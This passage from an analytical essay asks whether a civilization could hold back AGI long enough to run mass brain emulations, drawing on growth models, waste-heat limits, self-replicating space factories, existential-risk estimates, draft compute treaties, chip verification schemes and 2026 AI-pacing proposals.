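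The 3% figure is also based on a large AI industry making rapid progress by other means. On Earth in the 2020s, that progress is a good reason not to worry much about emulation research, since AGI will probably arrive before the researchers learn anything that would speed it up. In a civilization that had given up AI research to simulate people first, neuroscience might supply most of the new ideas about how to build a mind. Its emulation researchers would have to work out the rules by which synapses learn, test them on working pieces of brain, and share the results with thousands of colleagues who had access to enormous computers. A ban on AI research would do little to prevent AGI unless it also covered how those colleagues used the results.

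## How long would it take without AGI, and could the civilization survive that long?

A civilization that wants to simulate people before building AGI has to prevent AGI until its computers are large enough. If its energy use grew by 2% a year, roughly humanity's average since the 1960s, it would need about 330 years to power a billion simulated people on present chips. Better chips or self-copying factories in space could cut this to decades. It would face other dangers in the meantime, but they would have to be extreme to make survival as rare as the simulation argument's first proposition requires.

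### The time needed at steady growth

With steady growth, the wait is:

years = ln(energy needed / energy used now) / ln(1 + growth rate)

Humanity could already power a thousand simulated people. A billion would take about 700 times as much energy as humanity now uses. If energy use grew 2% a year, it would reach that level in ln(700) / ln(1.02), or about 330 years. It would reach the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, in about 1,540 years. Both times double at 1% growth and fall by a third at 3%.

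These figures assume that the civilization spends all its energy on simulation. If it could spare only a tenth, it would need ten times as much energy in total, which would take another 116 years of growth. More efficient chips would shorten the wait. At the estimated efficiency limit of conventional chips, simulating a billion people would take three and a half times the world's present energy use. Reaching that level would take 63 years of growth, or about 180 years if simulation gets a tenth of the total. With chips as efficient as a living brain, energy use would not need to grow.

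Waste heat limits how much of this growth can happen on Earth, because nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Simulating a billion people on present chips would release about 27 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, about seven times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A simple calculation gives about 7°C of warming, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour would add to that. At 2% growth a year, waste heat alone would match the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide after about 230 years.

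Changing the energy source would not solve this. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that an Earth-like planet whose energy use grows by about 1% a year becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth, whether the energy comes from its star or from fuels on the planet. So on present chips, the civilization would have to do much of its last century of growth in space. At about the Earth's distance from the Sun, solar panels that turned a third of sunlight into power would have to cover 31 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa. The computers would have to be in space too, since power beamed down to the planet would become heat there.

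### Would growth continue without AGI?

Growth of 2% a year for three centuries is a strong assumption. In many economic models, growth depends on people producing new ideas. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) examines what happens in these models if the population shrinks, as it eventually would if the low birth rates of rich countries spread and lasted.

In the simplest version, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the population. If income per person starts out growing at rate g and the population falls at rate η, income per person eventually levels off:

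final income / present income = e^(g/η)

With both rates at 1% a year, people end up 2.7 times as rich as today. If ideas also get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, people end up only 1.6–1.9 times as rich. Living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet".

Mass simulation depends on the size of the whole economy, so its outlook is worse than those figures suggest. In the simplest version with both rates at 1%, total output never grows. After 330 years, each person would be 2.6 times as rich as today, but the population would have fallen by 96%, leaving an economy a tenth of its present size. If the population fell by only 0.5% a year, total output would peak in about 140 years at 36% above today's level.

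A constant population would not be enough either. With the estimates Jones uses for how quickly ideas get harder to find, his equations imply that a constant population whose income starts out growing at 1% a year would take between 25 million and 11 billion years to increase its output 700-fold. To keep total output growing at 2% a year, the population would have to grow by about 1.5% a year, which would bring it to more than a trillion people after 330 years.

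Jones says that this is not a forecast, and the model leaves out several ways of escaping stagnation. People might stop dying of old age, groups with large families might come to dominate the population, or AI might take over the production of ideas. A civilization that gave up AGI could still use narrower AI in its laboratories, but not AI that could replace researchers altogether.

### Factories that copy themselves

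The number of workers limits total output in these models. Machines that build more machines would remove that limit, and the civilization could then expand without many new ideas. As an extreme case, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg propose in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) taking Mercury apart and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, a tenth of that energy goes into launching rock into space, and half the rock is suitable for making collectors. On these assumptions, the first panels would launch about five million tonnes in five years, enough for about 670 square kilometres of collectors. Each batch takes five years to process. The new collectors then send power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining.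 Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the whole planet would be dismantled in 31 years. In under 20 years, there would be enough collectors to power a billion simulated people on present chips.

Those 20 years begin only once somebody has designed a factory that can copy itself and delivered the first one. Engineers have worked on the problem for decades. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes a lunar factory that would start from 100 tonnes of equipment and build a duplicate in a year. In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), Philip Metzger and colleagues suggest an easier start, with simple machines that cannot fully copy themselves but build a more capable generation each time. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), Metzger estimates that this work and a lunar outpost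 would together take less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station.

Computer chips are the hardest part. Metzger and colleagues explain that a factory is far easier to design if it can import its electronics, because chip-making equipment is heavy and complicated. But the imports grow with the industry. Collectors for a billion simulated people would weigh about 18 billion tonnes, on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures. If even 1% of that had to come from Earth, rockets would have to launch 180 million tonnes, and they now launch thousands of tonnes a year. The simulation itself would also need trillions of chips, so the civilization would almost certainly have to learn to make them in space.

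The factories would need some machine intelligence, though perhaps much less than AGI. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that any task people can do can be automated. Taken literally, that includes AGI, but mining, smelting and assembly are a small part of what people can do. They also mention a fusion-powered probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980. It would take 500 years to copy itself but would need only "basic AI". The University of Oxford's *Silence in the sky* likewise describes the requirement as "advanced automation or basic artificial intelligence".

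Nature provides evidence that copying does not require intelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. But evolution had billions of years to remove faults from that design. Engineers without AGI would have to anticipate nearly everything that could go wrong, or station people nearby to deal with the rest. They could not control the machines from Earth, because a signal takes about 4 to 12 minutes to reach Mercury.

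Suppose each person on site could look after one square kilometre of collectors. Powering a billion simulated people would take nearly five million supervisors. A determined civilization might manage that, so it could probably reach this scale with limited automation. Capturing the Sun's whole output would take 4 × 10^16 supervisors. Even with ten billion, each would be responsible for some four million square kilometres, so capturing anything near the full output would require machines that could handle almost every problem without human help.

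### Other dangers on the way

Several technologies that would shorten the wait could also lead to disaster. The clearest case is molecular manufacturing, or building things atom by atom. Bostrom's estimates of future computing power rely on it. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. That is roughly enough arithmetic to emulate 1,700 people, so a million cubes could emulate more than a billion.

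Molecular manufacturing could also produce the planet-eating nanobots that Bostrom warns about. A factory that needed purified chemicals and an outside power supply could not spread the way those nanobots would, but engineers who could build such a factory would have solved many of the problems of building a nanobot that fed on soil. A civilization that avoided molecular manufacturing altogether would escape this danger, but it would take longer to become able to run mass simulations and would be exposed to the other dangers during that extra time.

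Engineered pathogens would be harder to avoid, since a civilization that studies brains closely enough to copy them will have advanced biology. Neuroscientists already use modified viruses to carry genes into neurons. Those viruses are harmless, but the skill of modifying viruses is also useful to someone planning a pandemic. Australian minister Andrew Leigh used bioterrorism as a case study in a lecture on extinction risk, and asked how new technology shifts the balance between attack and defence (Australian Treasury, 2026).

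Heavy industry in space would be dangerous because it handles so much energy. The power supply needed to simulate a billion people on present chips would deliver as much energy every second as a three-megaton bomb. Anyone who could aim a small part of that energy at a planet, as a beam or as fast-moving rock, could destroy cities. But the industry would also make it easier to live away from the planet, which would protect some people from a war or a plague at home.

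These dangers depend on time in different ways. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes "state risk", which continues for as long as a dangerous technology exists, from "transition risk", which comes from developing something new. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, so a civilization that takes twice as long to reach its goal will run about twice the risk from them. The first test of a self-replicating machine is mostly a transition risk, which the civilization faces only once, however quickly it advances.

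### The chance of surviving

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is δ, which may change over time, the chance of surviving for t years is:

S = e^(−total risk), where total risk is the sum of δ over those t years

If all dangers other than AI add up to a constant 8% chance of existential catastrophe per century, the chance of surviving t years is 0.92^(t/100), or 76% for 330 years and 28% for 1,540. The 8% is an assumption, since no one can measure such a risk. Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts contribute little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the chance of human extinction from natural disasters below 1 in 870,000 per year, which comes to under 0.2% even over 1,540 years.

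The answer for the longer period depends almost entirely on how the risk changes:

| Time needed | Risk stays at 8% a century | Risk starts there and halves every century | Risk starts there and doubles every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 years (a billion people, best conventional chips) | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| 330 years (a billion people, present chips) | 76% | 90% | 34% |
| 1,540 years (the Sun's whole output) | 28% | 89% | practically zero |

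Transition risks add to this constant risk. If the civilization also had to survive three dangerous inventions, each with a 5% chance of destroying it, its chance of lasting 330 years would fall from 76% to 65%.

Even the lower of these chances of survival, which assume constant risk, is high for the simulation argument, because a few successes among thousands of civilizations can be enough. Dangers other than AI would have to kill 94% of surviving civilizations every century to leave only one in ten thousand after 330 years, or 45% every century to leave that few after 1,540 years. So if almost no civilizations ever run mass simulations, these dangers are probably not the main reason, unless the wait is much longer than 1,540 years or the risk rises steeply.

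The wait could be much longer. Bostrom writes that his argument works equally well if the posthuman stage is hundreds of thousands of years away. The logic does hold, but a long wait makes his first proposition much more likely to be true. At a risk of 8% a century, the chance of lasting 100,000 years is less than one in 10^36. To keep that chance above one in ten thousand, the average risk would have to be below about 1% a century.

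Civilizations probably also differ in how much danger they face, which increases the share that survive for long periods. Suppose half face a risk of 1% a century and half face 15%. The average is still 8%, but 47% of them would last 1,540 years, compared with 28% if they all faced an 8% risk. About nine in ten survivors would be from the safer half.

Even a temporary disaster could cause a long delay. At 2% growth, a civilization would need 116 years to recover from a war that cut its energy use by 90%, and it could have another war in that time. A lasting collapse would prevent the simulations even if people survived. Bostrom counts such a collapse as one way for his first proposition to be true, since small societies without advanced technology might then live on Earth indefinitely.

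### Would growth make the civilization safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technological development can increase the total risk. If a civilization stops developing while it still has dangerous technologies, it faces the same state risk every year, and sooner or later a catastrophe will happen. Going back to an earlier level of technology wouldn't help for long either. A world returned to its condition in 1924 would probably be safer at first, but it would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

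To survive indefinitely, the civilization needs its yearly risk to fall towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that growing wealth could bring this about. In their model, consumption is C = A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that people do not give up for safety. The yearly risk is:

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

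Better technology raises the risk, and spending on safety lowers it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, and technology improves tenfold. If people change nothing, the risk also rises tenfold. If they cut x, the share of output they consume, from 1 to 0.2 and spend the rest on safety, the risk falls to 40% of its original level, and they still consume twice as much as before.

Poor societies have good reasons to accept dangerous technology, because extra consumption is worth a lot to them. Once people are rich, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose by dying, so the risk can rise and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, faster growth brings the safer period closer, so the civilization may face fewer years of risk overall even if the danger rises for a while. In the December 2025 version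 of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually positive and may well be high.

If they are right, giving up AGI brings a risk as well as a delay. It removes what may be the greatest danger, but it could also slow growth and leave the civilization exposed to its other dangerous technologies for longer. Spending on safety would delay mass simulation too. If the civilization gave up four-fifths of the energy it could have used, it would need another 81 years of 2% growth to make it up.

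The model does not show that this fall in risk will happen. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is passing through a brief "time of perils" before a safe future. According to Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for that view, but objects that an earlier version of the model tied risk to consumption, although new technology seems to cause the worst dangers. He adds that more work on safety may not be enough to control those dangers, and that real governments may not choose the best policy. Thorstad also argues that settling other planets would give little protection against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

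Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their current model survives this criticism. It does address the objection about consumption, because technology now raises the risk directly. But it still assumes that safety spending works and that a sensible planner chooses how much to spend. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that rival powers, however rich, may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Aschenbrenner warned in 2020 that nobody may be able to prevent an eventual catastrophe if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research fall quickly.

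The chance of survival also depends on whether safety improves with technology or with time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, as they might if institutions learned only from long experience. In that example, a civilization has some chance of surviving forever if technology advances slowly enough, but catastrophe is certain if it advances faster. Another commenter in the same discussion imagines a 1,000-year halt in growth and expects the risk to drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. If the risk instead stayed at 8% a century, the chance of surviving the halt would be 43%.

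A civilization waiting to simulate people can't stop growing unless it already has the computers. Its best chance would be to develop defences against pathogens and other weapons while it grows, before the technologies that make attacks easier, and to improve its chips so that it needs less growth.

### Could simulations help it survive?

The philosopher Jeffrey White suggests that a civilization may need to run simulations in order to survive, rather than surviving first and running them later. In *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, White (2015) argues that problems such as nuclear war involve politics, economics and psychology together, and that a civilization cannot safely solve them by trial and error. The civilization could instead build large, psychologically realistic simulations of societies, try out different policies and leaders in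 them, and show people where each choice would probably lead.

White bases this on existing research. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun builds simulated people who have drives and goals, learn from experience, and use symbols to share what they learn. Jun Tani's robots predict the results of their actions and adjust their intentions when the predictions fail. White expects researchers to combine such work into simulations of whole societies, which might eventually contain something like human minds.

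These simulations would explore possible futures, so they would not be ancestor simulations. But if White is right, nearly every civilization that reached a posthuman stage would already have run realistic simulations on the way. That would make the second proposition of Bostrom's simulation argument, that almost none of them ever run such simulations, much harder to believe.

If simulations cut the risk from 8% to 4% per century after the first century, the chance of lasting 1,540 years would rise from 28% to 51%. However, White does not show that simulations would reduce the risk this much, or that civilizations could not survive by other means, such as treaties and ordinary research. A government could also use good simulations of its citizens to find better ways of controlling them.

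Emulated people would be poorly suited to this kind of forecasting. A thousand might be available early, but on present kinds of chip they could run at no more than about five times normal speed, so a forecast of the next 50 years would take at least ten years. A thousand people would be enough for an opinion poll but too few to simulate a world with governments and armies. The civilization would probably use models that need less computing power, such as the language-model imitations of people that already run on a laptop and predict differences between groups. If their forecasts were good enough to prevent wars, White's method could help a civilization survive without simulating any conscious people.

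## Could a civilization keep the computers and hold AGI back?

The civilization also has to stop anyone from building AGI while its computing power grows. Limiting computing power is the most enforceable way, because large computers are expensive, hard to hide and depend on a few specialised factories. But mass simulation needs as much computing power as the civilization can get. The civilization could instead keep the computers and try to control what people run on them, which might work for a few decades. Holding AGI back for centuries, as the number of computers keeps growing, might require a single authority over all of them.

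### Limits on computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, has published a draft treaty to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide coalition to enforce the treaty. Its target is superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, but it is meant to stop progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

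The draft bans training any AI with more than 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 had used. Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared facility and constantly monitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

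Emulating one person takes about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1,250 times that limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. Larger machines would need proportionally less time:

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the unmonitored limit | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster | 16 | 1 | 2 years |
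| One emulated person | 20,000 | 1,250 | 14 hours |
| A thousand people | 20 million | 1.25 million | 50 seconds |
| A billion people | 20 trillion | 1.25 trillion | 50 microseconds |

No real machine could coordinate its chips well enough to train a model in 50 microseconds, but the figure shows roughly how much spare capacity a simulating civilization would have to guard.

The draft treaty does not ban large computers, so a declared facility could in principle run a simulation, but doing so might count as illegal training. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), experts disagree about whether limits should cover only a model's initial training or also later improvements and everyday use. These stages can't be separated in an emulated brain, which learns as it runs. The treaty defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition or learning,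 which arguably includes an emulated person. Its definition of training covers every kind of learning method. If this counted as training, emulating one woman at 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s would require the inspectors' approval after five hours and would break the ban after 19 days. The treaty's technical body could grant an exception, but either the United States or China could veto it.

The draft also allows a cap on how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country can stockpile enough to race ahead if it leaves the treaty. Factories could replace old chips and expand modestly. A thousand-person simulation might fit under such a cap, since it needs about as many chips as the world had at the end of 2025. A billion-person simulation needs a million times as many, which would take about 285 years to reach if the stock grew by 5% a year.

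Monitoring gets harder as the number of chips grows. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a hidden data centre with 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. If inspectors accounted for 99.9999% of the chips in a machine simulating a billion people, the missing 20 million would still be more than the whole world had at the end of 2025.

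A fixed limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose training AGI would take 10^29 FLOP with today's methods. The machine that emulates one person would need about 160 years for that training. After ten years of improvement at that rate, it would need one day. Unless research stopped, the treaty would have to lower its limits every year and would eventually have to regulate home computers.

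Limits on training would also be useless once someone had trained an AGI and copies had spread. A leading model runs on perhaps 8 to 16 H100s, so an AGI of similar size could run on a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor.

### Controlling what the computers run

A civilization could make chips that run only approved programs, instead of restricting the number of chips. Each chip would check for a digital signature before starting a program, and the authorities could disable the chip remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop locks that could withstand secret tampering by a capable government. Replacing the existing chips might then take another four years, though they think engineers could modify old ones in one or two years.

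The authorities would have to check that every chip had a working lock and that no factory was making chips without one. They would also have to keep the signing keys secret, because one stolen key might unlock trillions of chips.

Brain emulation poses its own problem, which even perfect locks would not solve. An emulator, the program that runs an emulated brain, will run any wiring diagram loaded into it, whether the diagram was copied from a person's brain or made by an engineer who enlarged a piece of mouse cortex. If the authorities approved the emulator without checking the diagrams, people could also use it to run brain-like AI.

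Inspectors could require laboratories to keep slices of each scanned brain, and compare a random sample with the wiring diagram. This would work on the first day of a simulated life, but after twenty years of learning, the emulated person's synapses would no longer match the slices. The inspectors would then also need a record of how the synapses had changed.

Simpler restrictions on hardware would help less than they do with ordinary AI. The draft treaty suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which makes it hard to train a large model but still lets people use one. An emulation could not run under such a limit, because its 20,000 chips must exchange signals every 100 microseconds. Manufacturers could instead leave out the circuits that multiply large tables of numbers, which a brain model uses little, but this would slow AI training only about fifteenfold. A machine emulating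 one person would then reach the treaty's training limit in nine days instead of 14 hours.

Inspectors could also examine the software while it runs. Under the draft treaty, operators declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors repeat some of the calculations to see whether the results match. Cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic provide a further check. The International Atomic Energy Agency already watches more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras. At 100,000 chips per site, a billion-person simulation would need 200 million sites, so automated systems would have to do nearly all the inspecting.

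Inspectors who repeat an emulated person's calculations make her live through part of her life again, whereas repeating a weather forecast's calculations is harmless. If they checked 1% of a billion-person simulation this way, ten million people would be reliving part of their lives at any given moment.

The draft treaty also requires operators to switch chips off whenever inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. If the chips were running a simulation, this would stop everyone living on them. The operators could restart those people later from saved copies, but a government might hesitate to stop a million people because of one odd meter reading, and someone hiding an AI project could exploit that hesitation.

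### Banning research

A research ban would address the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. Scher and colleagues want to prohibit work that would make general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but can't see how a limit on computing would last without such restrictions. Larger training runs could use only techniques on an approved list.

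Verifying this means finding out what people are working on. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to track through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. The attempt to hold AGI back could still fail if someone found a method that needed far less computing. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind modern language models), saved as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress.

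A civilization working on brain emulation would find such a ban especially hard to write, because AI developers could use what its neuroscientists learn about synapses. Banning that research would prevent anyone from finishing an emulation. If the ban exempted it, the government could keep the results secret, as governments do with nuclear weapons research, and let only a few cleared teams combine them. But a learning rule that fits on one page is easier to smuggle out than enriched uranium, and each result would have to stay secret for as long as the ban lasted.

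The draft treaty would probably allow neuron-tracing software, since it permits narrow AI and lists self-driving cars and medical technology among the possible exceptions. Someone would have to decide whether each new system was still narrow.

### A monopoly on computing

A government could avoid much of this checking by owning all the large computers. The draft treaty would instead let data centres remain privately owned as long as inspectors had access to them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

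A monopoly would suit mass simulation in one respect, because the simulation could use a huge number of chips without any private citizen controlling them. If a civilization of ten billion people equally divided the chips needed to simulate a billion people, each person would have 2,000 H100-equivalents, 125 times the treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

But someone would have to verify what the government did with its own computers. The government would have the means to build AGI and could expect to gain great power by doing so. One faction might try it in secret, or a new leader might cancel the policy. If several governments each had a monopoly at home, they would need a treaty to check on one another, and the problems of inspection would return.

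avecplezir (2026), in *Why Civilization Goes Virtual*, imagines a more thorough version, in which most minds live as software. Matter and energy are lying around for anyone to misuse in the physical world, but in a virtual one the platform hands out computing power and memory, and can cut off anything that starts to spread. Ordinary life could then be mostly free, with strict controls only on actions that affect the physical world. The proposal depends on whoever runs the platform. An operator who can cap a dangerous program can also cap a dissident, and nobody inside could stop the operator from building AGI.

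Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse their tools for centralising chips and tracking researchers, but argue that uncontrolled development is worse because it might leave one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary halt, which would give people time to set up better institutions. It is a weaker defence of a monopoly that has to last for centuries, because the institutions might decay.

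### Does a lasting ban require a singleton?

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, gives a general reason to think that controlling a dangerous technology might require very strong government. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, a civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, no global authority can solve serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a destructive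 technology however much it harmed them.

Bostrom leaves open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but AGI could be what he calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If AGI became cheap enough to build at home and one person in ten billion tried each year, a planet of ten billion people would average one attempt a year, and the authorities would have to stop every one. For such technologies, Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everybody, for instance through a device that each person has to wear.

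According to Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If this is right, a civilization that continues research can't avoid AGI by losing interest in it, because somebody will eventually build it. To keep advancing without AGI, the civilization would have to block that one technology everywhere, for as long as it lasts, while developing nearly everything else.

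An authority able to hold AGI back would have to override any state that wanted to build it. This would make the authority nearly a singleton, so the civilization would avoid rule by an AI but accept a political power that nobody could challenge.

The weakest step in this argument is the requirement that the ban last forever. The completion conjecture is about what people will eventually build, not when or in what order. Mass simulation could come first and AGI a thousand years later without contradicting it. The conjecture is also unproven. Societies have left some possible technologies undeveloped for a long time, though it is hard to tell whether they gave them up or postponed them.

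Rival powers have also restrained dangerous technologies by treaty, without any authority above them. In the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits that required each to retire more than four thousand nuclear warheads. The two sides inspected each other hundreds of times in the first few years and met the limits by the end of 2001. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, has a worse record. It probably kept some countries from becoming nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons.

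A ban on AGI would have to work better than either START I or the non-proliferation treaty. A few hidden warheads would hardly have mattered under START I, because both sides kept thousands. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to be stricter than the non-proliferation treaty because a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, could cause a disaster.

But a ban that is likely to fail eventually may still last long enough. With a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74% chance of lasting 30 years and a 53% chance of lasting 63 years, the time needed to power a billion simulated people on the best conventional chips. It would have a 4% chance of lasting the 330 years needed with present chips. Even 4% is a lot for the simulation argument. The yearly chance of collapse would have to be about 2.8% for only one ban in ten thousand to last 330 years.

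This calculation assumes that the ban gets no harder to enforce, but enforcement would probably get harder as chips became more plentiful, algorithms improved and knowledge of the brain grew. If the risk of collapse started at 1% a year and doubled every 50 years, the ban would have a 37% chance of lasting 63 years and practically no chance of lasting 330. So a treaty between rivals might hold long enough if a civilization could simulate people within a few decades, but a civilization that needed centuries would probably have to be much closer to a singleton.

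Even a treaty might give a few powers control over simulation. In the draft, the United States and China start as the only members of a council that governs all large computing facilities, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Mass simulation depends on those facilities, so a single objecting member could prevent it. The council is still not a singleton in Bostrom's full sense, because neither country rules the other and they could remain rivals in everything else.

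The public might also grow tired of the ban. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or about 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases their life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

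This is true for any x below 97%. In versions of the model where waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is usually a few years at most. Bostrom leaves out future generations, who might lose far more from extinction, and he notes elsewhere that their interests can justify very long delays. But voters and rulers often put their own lives first, and each generation under a centuries-long ban would have the same reason to end it.

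A civilization could reduce that pressure by curing ageing without AGI. If people already expected to live another 1,000 years, the same inequality would favour launching only if the risk were below 29%. Brain emulation might have a similar effect if people regarded being copied as a way to survive.

### Restraint in late 2026

On Earth, the idea of slowing AI down became much more respectable in 2026, but few of the leading proposals would delay AGI for long. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories disagree about what the tools should be, and one thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers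 urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement would not delay AGI by itself, though it could lead to something that would.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed delays to AI development. In a September essay, he argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent tests, outside evaluators inside each company, a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors, and control over the overall pace of progress. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

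The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to develop the next one. If reaching AGI took four such models, the waits would add at most eight months to a year, and probably less, because people and older models could keep working. The government could also block models it judged unsafe, which might cause longer delays. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan but doubts that its tests and audits would be strong enough.

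According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would rather block models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap computing power. That would suit a civilization that wanted to simulate people, because it could keep all its computers. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so Scher and colleagues resort to counting FLOP.

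The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would manage AGI without holding it back. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies agreed that each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. None of these measures requires a company to stop or wait. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord is also voluntary and sets no penalties.

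Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An American ban could hold back the companies it covered, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

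A civilization that wanted to emulate people first would need far longer than any of these delays, since even the optimistic forecasts for human emulation are for the late 2040s. The 2026 post that expected a $100 million emulation programme to bring AGI forward by about a day also guessed how likely a suitable moratorium is. It gave a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people could make AI safer in a way nobody could achieve more cheaply. If so, it gave another 10% chance that world politics would allow a moratorium:

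10% × 10% = 1%

Both figures are guesses, and they describe a different situation from mass simulation without AGI. In the post's scenario, AGI already exists and helps researchers finish an emulation in about a year, while the world holds off on anything more powerful. A civilization without AGI would need decades to do the same work. On the other hand, it might want simulated people for reasons unrelated to AI safety, so the first 10% need not apply. If the chance of getting a moratorium before AGI were also 10%, and the moratorium then had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of getting one that lasted 30 years would be about 5%.

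## Would a society of emulated people stay free of AGI, catastrophe and a singleton?

If a civilization holds AGI back long enough to copy a person, and then runs a billion copies, it has carried out a mass simulation, whether the copies live in a replica of the past or work in the civilization's economy. So it may need to stay free of AGI only until it has enough computers to run them, and an economy of cheap copies might build those computers within a decade. But such an economy would also speed up AI research, give employers a strong reason to replace emulated people with engineered software, and make it easier for one group to take control. The civilization might reach a billion copies, but it probably wouldn't stay free of both AGI and a singleton for long afterwards.

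### An economy of copies

Hanson, who expects emulation to come before AGI, imagines an emulated contract lawyer. A lender offers to pay for a copy of her, and the copy would repay the loan from its earnings. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. As long as contract lawyers earn more than a copy costs to run, somebody can profit by making another, so the number of copies rises and wages fall. Wages stop falling at the lowest level any capable emulated lawyer will accept, and by then a large share of all contract lawyers may be copies of one woman. Copies can also learn other trades, so wages fall in those trades too.

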